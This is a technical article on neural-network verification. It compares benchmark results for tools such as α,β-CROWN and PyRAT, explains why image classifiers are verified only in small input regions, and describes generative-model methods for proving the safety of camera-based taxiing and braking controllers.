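The image-generator benchmark has five inputs, like ACAS Xu, but much larger networks, with at least 500,000 parameters. One input is the distance to a car ahead, and the other four form a noise vector that varies the scene. A generator turns these inputs into an image, and a second network uses the image to estimate the distance. The verifier must determine whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance while the inputs vary within narrow ranges.

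α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 queries, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. nnenum, CORA and NNV, which each proved more than 90 percent of the true ACAS Xu properties, completed no proofs here, even though the average time limit was about nine times as long.

Low input dimension is therefore not enough to make a query easy for every tool. Network size may not be the only reason, since some of these networks contain vision transformers, whose non-ReLU operations some tools handle badly or not at all. The LinearizeNN benchmark chains an image generator to an aircraft taxiing controller. It has four inputs and 203,000 parameters, about 15 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and nine tools solved all 60 of its queries.

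### Certificates for a whole state space

Yujie Yang of Tsinghua University and colleagues proposed the cersyve benchmark, in which each query covers every state of a control system within fixed limits. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

The benchmark concerns safety certificates, which are functions that mark some of a system's states as safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state breaks the safety constraints, and that the controller always moves the system from a marked state to another marked state. Since no step can leave the marked set, the proof covers runs of any length that start inside it. The network in the query contains both the controller and a model of the system's dynamics. This approach avoids the long chain of network runs in the closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu, but someone first has to find a suitable certificate,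 and the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

Of the 12 queries, 6 are true and 6 are false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all of them, and α,β-CROWN needed less than 3 seconds for each proof. PyRAT and CORA missed one.

On problems with two to six inputs and a large region, SuperSimple found all six counterexamples without splitting but completed none of the proofs, which required a search. On a malware-classification benchmark with about 4,000 inputs, it proved 120 of the 121 properties known to be true with one round of bounds. The number of inputs affects the size of the search only when the first bounds fail.

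The LSNC-ReLU benchmark shows that even small networks can be hard for some tools to verify. It concerns the stability of a simulated drone with six state variables, and Ladner and colleagues list its network at 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds. PyRAT found 8 of the 12 counterexamples and NNV found 9, but neither proved any of the 68 true properties. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and had worked on such problems for years, so its tool may be unusually well suited to them.

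### Freeing more of the inputs

The VGG-16 benchmark comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of free input dimensions. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built all 18 of its queries on the same network and varied how many pixels were free to change, from one to the entire image.

Standard VGG-16 has about 13.5 million ReLUs, but a query that lets only one pixel vary leaves most of the early ones constant. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a 3 by 3 patch of the image. One pixel lies in at most nine such patches, and the layer computes 64 values for each patch, so at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs can change. In the second layer, at most 1,600 of another 3.2 million can change. The affected area keeps growing with depth, but the variation that reaches later layers comes from a single pixel.

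α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. It took between 9 and 26 seconds on the first 15 queries listed, and between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds on the last three. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved the first 15 and none of the last three, while Vibecheck solved one of the three. The average limit was 20 minutes, so even the winner had little time to spare.

Every query uses the same network, so network size can't explain the 40-fold jump in time. The number of freed values is the obvious candidate, but Ladner and colleagues don't report it for each query, and the images and widths may differ too. The three long times are within 5 percent of each other. Branching search times usually vary more, so α,β-CROWN may have spent most of this time on one very large bound calculation.

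Two other benchmarks have hundreds of inputs but let only a few of them vary. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator distorts a fixed image of a handwritten digit, and a classifier must still recognise the digit. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 hold the fixed image and 8 control the distortion. Six tools, including CORA and PyRAT, solved all 72 queries.

The number of inputs a network accepts is a poor guide to difficulty when a query holds most of them fixed. In a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, networks with 400 to 800 inputs predict the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. The robustness queries let 2 to 16 readings change by 5 to 40 percent, and other queries check how the prediction responds to a trend or to given ranges of readings. Seven tools solved all 62 queries, and PyRAT took less than 1.5 seconds for each of the last 23 in the list.

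### Equal hidden layers, different training

The CORA benchmark, proposed by the developers of the tool of the same name, has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs. The networks classify images from three datasets, one with 784 inputs per image and two with 3,072. Each dataset has one network trained in the standard way and two trained with methods intended to make verification easier. The time limit averages only 30 seconds per query.

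α,β-CROWN solved 152 of the 180 queries and PyRAT 150. Most were easy to refute, since 127 of α,β-CROWN's answers are counterexamples and SuperSimple found 126.

The published results don't identify the image collection or training method for each query, but the order of the queries gives some clues. The 26 properties that at least one tool proved are all multiples of three positions apart in the list, as expected if the list cycles through the three training methods and only one of them produced networks that the tools could prove robust. The first 60 queries probably concern the 784-input networks, because Bright takes about 1.25 seconds to find a counterexample for those queries and about 2.75 seconds for the rest.

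If that reading is right, the outcomes are:

| Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 3,072 | 6 | 108 | 6 |

The networks with more inputs then have fewer undecided queries, 5 percent instead of 35 percent. This is because most of them aren't robust at the tested images and finding a counterexample takes a second or two, not because they are easier to prove robust. A high share of solved queries can therefore mean that the properties were false, so the numbers of proofs and counterexamples need to be considered separately.

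### Larger image classifiers

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. These networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. TinyImageNet has 9,408 inputs, about three times as many as CIFAR-100, which has 3,072. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 160 of 200 queries on CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 on TinyImageNet. PyRAT did slightly worse on TinyImageNet, solving 110 queries compared with 119 on CIFAR-100.

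The vision transformers are much smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but have the same 3,072 inputs. Each input value may change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties and PyRAT proved 70. The type of operation matters more here than the number of parameters. Transformers multiply varying quantities by each other and use the softmax function, which is curved, so fixing the ReLUs as on or off doesn't make the network affine. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers that round their internal values to +1 or −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

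ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, each in about a second, while no other tool proved more than 123. This would be a large advance, but it needs independent confirmation. The benchmark leaves out nearly all queries with counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof.

The best evidence on network width comes from a different set of image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained ordinary and widened versions of the same seven-layer network, using a method that optimises guaranteed bounds along with accuracy. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

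| Images and allowed change | Ordinary width: timeouts | Widened: timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 658 (6.6%) | 1,433 (14.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 134 (1.3%) | 132 (1.3%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 236 (2.4%) | 401 (4.0%) |

The two networks in each row were tested on the same images, with the same number of inputs and the same box width. Widening the network roughly doubled the number of timeouts in two cases and made no difference in the third. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because training can produce different functions in the two networks. For CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, for example, the wider network classified slightly more images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove fewer of them robust.

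The networks trained for changes of 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though each side of the box was four times as long. One reason is that they misclassified about 43 percent of the images, and a misclassified image is already a counterexample. But the difference remains among correctly classified images, of which about 2 percent timed out at 8/255, compared with 8 to 17 percent at 2/255. Training for a wider box seems to have made the networks easier to bound but much less accurate.

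### The benchmarks side by side

The time limits below are averages, calculated from each benchmark's total time and number of queries.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Free inputs | Parameters | Region checked | Time limit | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 2 | 2 | 17k–67M | Whole square | 600 s | 32 of 32 (100%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 2–6 | 1k–4k | Whole state space | 90 s | 12 of 12 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
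| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 6 | 275 | Ring-shaped part of state space | 27 s | 80 of 80 (100%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Image generator | 5 | 5 | 500k–68M | Narrow input ranges | 1,030 s | 20 of 21 (95%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| safeNLP | 30 | 30 | 4k | Box around variants of a sentence | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) | 1,047 of 1,080 (97%) |
| Distribution shift | 792 | Probably 8 | 342k–855k | Distortions of one image | 300 s | 72 of 72 (100%) | 72 of 72 (100%) |
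| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | All | 575k or 1.1M | Box around one image | 30 s | 152 of 180 (84%) | 150 of 180 (83%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | All | 2.5M–3.8M | Box around one image | 100 s | 160 of 200 (80%) | 119 of 200 (60%) |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | All | 3.6M | Box around one image | 100 s | 177 of 200 (89%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | All | 68k–76k | Box around one image | 100 s | 123 of 200 (62%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
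| VGG-16 | 150,528 | One pixel to all | 138M | Changes to one image | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 (100%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

These rows are not directly comparable. The average time limit ranges from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, and giving every query 20 minutes would presumably raise the shares in the middle of the table. The input regions differ even more. A lattice query covers the network's whole input square, while a transformer query lets each input value move by less than half a percent of its range in either direction.

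Filtering distorts the image results in particular. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude queries that simple linear bounds could already prove. That is why SuperSimple proved nothing on the first two, and the other tools would have solved a larger share of an unfiltered set. Kaulen's networks show roughly how large this effect can be. α,β-CROWN settled 95 percent of the 60,000 original queries within 1,000 seconds each. Kaulen chose 60 of these for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved only 38 (63 percent). The time limit was also shorter, but the choice of queries probably matters more.

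The lattice benchmark could be distorted in the other direction, by a large share of false properties. Its thresholds should fall inside the range of outputs about half the time, which always makes the property false, and the remaining properties should be equally likely to be true or false. About three quarters should therefore have counterexamples, which are easy to find when the network has only two inputs. In the 2026 selection, however, only 12 of the 32 properties were false, so the tools' good results there rest mainly on proofs.

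Comparing results with earlier competitions doesn't easily correct for these differences. Kaulen and colleagues report 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025, compared with 24 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won and PyRAT came third in both years, but PyRAT ran on different machines, so a change in its score would reflect both the hardware and the software.

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard a query is. Tools can prove properties of lattice networks with 67 million parameters in seconds but fail on transformers with 70,000. Among networks of the same kind, larger ones usually take longer to verify, though the increase can be small. When only a few inputs are free to vary, a complete check over a large region is possible. The best tools solved almost every such query, but some weaker tools failed even with five or six inputs.

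The benchmarks don't reliably show how fast verification time grows with the number of free inputs. An experiment to measure this would free progressively more inputs of one trained network, keep the image, box width and time limit fixed, and record how many subproblems the verifier needs. It would also have to separate true properties from false ones, because freeing more inputs can only add counterexamples, and a query may become easier once its property is false.

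## Why image-sized inputs are checked only in small regions

Verifiers generally check image classifiers only around single images. For checks over all images, the lack of a usable property is often as large an obstacle as the computation required. Computation is the usual explanation, and an image does have too many pixels for a search that divides the whole input space into small boxes. But some complete checks do cover every possible image.

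### Counting boxes and images

Splitting each pixel's range in half divides the input space of a 28 by 28 greyscale image into 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values, the number is 2^3072, or about 10^925. Each box is still very large, because every input value can vary over half its original range.

Checking every possible input isn't feasible for images either. Jia and Rinard did this for collision-avoidance networks by adding a layer that rounds inputs to a grid, which had 860,672 points. Digital images wouldn't need the rounding layer, since each pixel usually has only 256 levels, but there are 256^784 possible 784-pixel greyscale images, or about 10^1888.

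Both counts assume that the verifier handles every part of the space separately, but it may not have to. In a classifier with no hidden layers, the difference between two scores is an affine function of the pixels. A verifier can find the minimum of this function over all possible images by setting each pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its weight, which takes one pass for any number of pixels. A verifier can sometimes avoid handling each part separately even when the network has hidden neurons. For the network of separate pairs in the section on input splitting, a single linear relaxation proved the property over the full range of all 784 inputs.

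The number of boxes therefore matters only if the bounds fail on large boxes. For image classifiers, they usually do.

### Why bounds fail on the full range

Suppose a first-layer neuron has 784 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and its input pixels range from 0 to 1. Starting from a uniform mid-grey image, each pixel can change by up to 0.5 in either direction, so the neuron's value can change by up to 784 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 39.2. An image with white pixels at the positive weights and black pixels at the negative ones reaches this limit exactly. Random noise rarely changes the value by more than 2.5, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel.

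With such a wide range, almost every neuron is unstable. If the neuron's value on the grey image is 0, the upper line of its relaxation allows a ReLU output of 19.6 instead of 0.

Different neurons also reach their extremes on different images. Suppose the weights of two neurons have the same sign on half the pixels and opposite signs on the other half. The image that raises the first neuron by 39.2 leaves the second unchanged. No image raises their sum by more than 39.2, but interval bounds allow an increase of 78.4 because they bound each neuron separately. A linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence between neurons, but with hundreds of unstable neurons its errors add up, and later layers can amplify them.

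### Narrow boxes with all their dimensions

A local robustness query with a radius of 1/255 still lets every pixel vary, but only by one brightness level in each direction. The table shows the effect on a layer of 500 neurons like the one above, if their values at the centre of the box are spread evenly between −3 and 3. The error in the last column is the height of the upper line above the ReLU at 0, where the gap is largest.

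| Change allowed per pixel | Range around the centre value | Unstable neurons (of 500) | Average error per unstable neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | ±0.31 | about 51 | 0.10 |
| 2/255 | ±0.61 | about 102 | 0.20 |
| 8/255 | ±2.46 | about 410 | 0.82 |
| Full range | ±39.2 | 500 | 19.6 |

Doubling a small radius doubles both the number of unstable neurons and their average error, so the total error grows fourfold. Increasing the radius from 1/255 to the full range multiplies the total error by nearly 1,900.

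Suppose each neuron contributes to the final score with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and the correct label leads by at least 1 everywhere in the box. At 1/255, the triangle relaxation's errors add up to at most about 0.26. This is less than the lead, so the relaxation proves the property without splitting, even though 51 unstable neurons have 2^51 possible patterns. At 2/255, the total error can reach 1.05, which exceeds the lead, so the verifier may have to search. On the full range, it can reach about 490. A trained network won't match these figures exactly, but they show how shrinking the region can make a query feasible without removing any of the 784 dimensions.

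As the radius grows, the correct label's smallest score lead within the box also shrinks. Eventually the box contains an image that the network labels differently. The query is then false and may become easy again. The hardest radii therefore tend to lie between those where simple bounds can prove that the label never changes and those where an attack quickly finds a counterexample. Over the full input range, the claim that the label never changes is false for any classifier that uses at least two labels.

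Little evidence isolates the effect of the radius on verification time. ReluVal proved fewer digit images safe when the allowed change doubled from one brightness level to two, but some of the images it didn't prove safe may have real counterexamples. The certified-training networks don't isolate the effect either, because Kaulen trained each one for its own radius. The traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe tests the same images at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, but no tool proved any of its properties.

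Image queries cover a far smaller fraction of their input space than ACAS Xu queries do, although they are only moderately narrower in each dimension. An image box with a radius of 1/255 covers about 0.8 percent of each pixel's range, while the sides of the ACAS Xu property 9 box cover about 3 percent of their ranges on average (the geometric mean). The property 9 box contains one part in 32 million of its input space's volume, but the image box, with 3,072 dimensions, contains about one part in 10^6468.

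### What should hold for every image?

Even with unlimited time, a verifier needs a property to check. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter by limits on distance, angle and speed, but no such limits on pixel values define the set of all pedestrian images.

Suppose one image shows a dark figure on the left of a white background, and another shows a dark figure on the right. Any box that contains both images also contains the image made by taking the brighter value at each pixel. If the figures don't overlap, that image is completely white, so a query that requires the label "pedestrian" throughout the box also requires it for an empty scene.

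A more complicated shape than a box could exclude the white image, but nobody knows how to write down the right one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car 5 metres ahead. Such images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Most pixel arrays look like noise and have no correct label.

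One solution is to choose a property that makes sense for noise too. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines the network's confidence in a label as that label's score minus the highest other score. Its verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest confidence threshold above which a given change, such as a shift, a brightness change or a black square, never alters the label. The threshold applies to every possible pixel array of the input size, including every real image.

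One test placed a black 3 by 3 square at the centre of images given to a handwritten-digit classifier. Within a three-hour limit, VHAGaR found the exact confidence above which the square can never turn a "2" into a "3". Sampling gave a threshold only a third as high, which would have wrongly suggested that all classifications with confidence between the two thresholds were safe.

VHAGaR expresses the question as a mixed-integer program and adds constraints that link the original and changed images. The two images differ only in a nine-pixel square, so the network's computations on them have much in common, which probably helps the solver. VHAGaR doesn't always finish. Across several small-image datasets, the average gap between its lower and upper bounds on the threshold was 1.9 after at most three hours, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

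Complete checks over the whole space of images are possible for some networks and properties, but they are harder to interpret than local checks. If the worst case is a noise image, the threshold may be higher than real images require, and few real images may reach it. In theory, the check could be restricted to meaningful images, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there is generally no formal description of them.

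### Four inputs in place of 128 pixels

A generative model can provide an approximate description. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used one to verify a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is a different researcher from Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

The controller receives an 8 by 16 greyscale image from a camera on the wing, so it has 128 inputs. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and its heading error, θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The safety property is about p and θ, which are not inputs of the controller.

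To connect them, Sydney Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and trained a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN. A cGAN's generator learns to produce images for a given condition, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the condition is the aircraft's position and heading. Two more inputs, called latent variables, account for other differences between images, such as which part of a centre-line dash is visible.

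They then trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate the first one. Feeding its output into the controller gives a single network that maps four inputs (the aircraft's state and the latent variables) to the estimates that determine the steering.

The verification works as follows:

1. It divides the states, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
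2. For each cell, a branch-and-bound search finds the smallest and largest steering angles to within 0.0001, over all allowed values of the latent variables.
3. The equations of motion turn these limits into a set of cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Following these steps forwards or backwards shows which cells can lead off the runway and where the aircraft can end up.

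The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. It also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

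Sydney Katz and colleagues don't report how long this took, but Cai and colleagues give times for their own analyses of the same system. Analyzing one control step at a time took about 51 hours of machine time, and analyzing two steps together took about 3,955 hours.

The queries in the LinearizeNN benchmark test whether this joined network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula in each part of the input space. If it does, an engineer can analyse the aircraft's motion with those formulas instead of the network.

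### From taxiing to braking

The taxiing analysis loses accuracy partly because each step combines the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, even though the controller steers the other way when the heading error is large. Interval bounds lose accuracy in the same way when they include cases where two opposed ReLUs both reach 1. The taxiing analysis also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step, and the excess accumulates.

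Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by including the equations of motion in the calculation. They reduce the second by joining several steps into one larger network, which removes the rounding between them. On the taxiing system, the final region around the centre line shrank from 661 cells to 383 with one joined step and 240 with two.

They also applied the method to an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle, using a 32 by 32 greyscale image. The generator takes the distance and four latent variables as inputs. A grid divides distances of 0 to 60 metres and speeds of 0 to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells.

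Cai and colleagues couldn't prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres, but a cell is 60 centimetres long. Rounding up to whole cells lets the car advance a full cell in every step, so in the analysis even an almost stationary car 60 metres away eventually hits the obstacle.

Joining more steps helps, but each step has its own four latent variables, so a three-step network has 14 inputs. It also contains three copies of the generator and controller. A newer analysis by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell on the same generator:

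| Analysis of the greyscale system | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, two steps | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

Akinwande and colleagues first look for collisions by simulation, then apply methods that need increasingly more computation to the remaining cells. The most productive of these methods, which proved 3,774 cells safe, follows the car forwards for part of the time and works backwards from a collision for the rest. If the two sets of states don't meet, the cell is safe. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on cells that the three-step method had left undecided.

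The grid is small because it has only two state variables. Dividing each into 100 parts gives 10,000 cells, and a third variable divided the same way would raise the number to a million.

The image network's size and design affect how much can be verified, even when the number of free inputs stays the same. For a colour version of the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues tried three networks for reading the distance and gave each about 10 hours of processor time. They proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network (the kind used in transformers) of 112,000 parameters, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. The largest network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the other two.

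The competition's image-generator benchmark comes from the same line of work but checks only a single run. Its distance estimator is the discriminator from the same cGAN as the generator, so a proof shows that two parts of one model agree over a narrow range of inputs, but nothing about a braking controller.

### Distortions with one or a few parameters

For some changes to an image, a formula can replace the generator. A change in brightness adds the same number b to every pixel and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. For a fixed image, b is the only free input. The clipping is exactly ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), where t is the pixel's value plus b, so it fits into the network as an extra layer.

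With 256 brightness levels, pixels can reach a cut-off only when b is a multiple of 1/255, so the range of b from −1 to 1 splits into at most 510 intervals. Within each interval, the whole image changes along a straight line. A verifier can check the classifier along these lines however many pixels the image has. A box that let each pixel make the same changes independently could cover the whole input space.

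Shear, which slants an image sideways, is harder to describe with a simple formula when the examples come from real data. The distribution-shift benchmark uses a generator that has learned this distortion. Another network selects a typical distortion for a given digit, and the query covers a small region around that distortion in the generator's latent space. The resulting images can differ from the original by much more than a few brightness levels per pixel, but they are all variations of a single image.

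In the MetaRoom benchmark, a classifier has to recognise an object in a room as the camera moves slightly forwards or turns slightly. One parameter describes the movement, but the benchmark's designers computed the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during it and used those limits as the input box. The query therefore has 5,376 free inputs instead of one, and the box includes combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

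This makes the query compatible with ordinary verification tools, but the movements are tiny, typically limited to 0.01 millimetres in either direction, or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of forward movement would take about 500 boxes of this size, which is manageable because the camera moves along a single line. Dividing each of three directions of movement and three of rotation into 500 parts would give about 10^16 boxes.

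### The gap between generated and real images

A proof about a joined network covers only the images its generator can produce. For the taxiing aircraft, the generator's training images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. Sydney Katz and colleagues also reduced the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because images generated near the ends of the wider range had visible flaws. They left other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

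Searching for the closest generated image to each training image measures how well the generator covers the training set. This can reveal a poor generator, such as one version that failed to reproduce large parts of the centre-line dashes. But it can't reveal conditions that are missing from both the generated and the training images.

Even an excellent generator with four inputs can produce only a four-dimensional surface within the 128-dimensional space of images. A little sensor noise will almost always move a real image off that surface. Sydney Katz and colleagues suggest that future work add small pixel changes to the generated images. This would cover some of the noise, but it would make all 128 pixels free inputs again, within narrow limits.

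The allowed range of the latent variables matters just as much. Cai and colleagues trained the braking system's generator on four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, but proved results only for values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw puts all four variables in that range about once in 250 million times. The proofs therefore cover a wide range of distances and speeds, but probably very little of the variation in appearance that the generator learned.

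Akinwande and colleagues address this in their colour version with latent variables that have a physical meaning, such as lighting, so that a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. Their image model has only 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour generator, and it reproduces unseen simulator images more accurately. They used it to settle more than 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed. This suggests that a generator doesn't have to be large to be useful, although any generator makes the joined network deeper, and depth can make verification hard even with one input. They measured accuracy only on simulated images and state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces.
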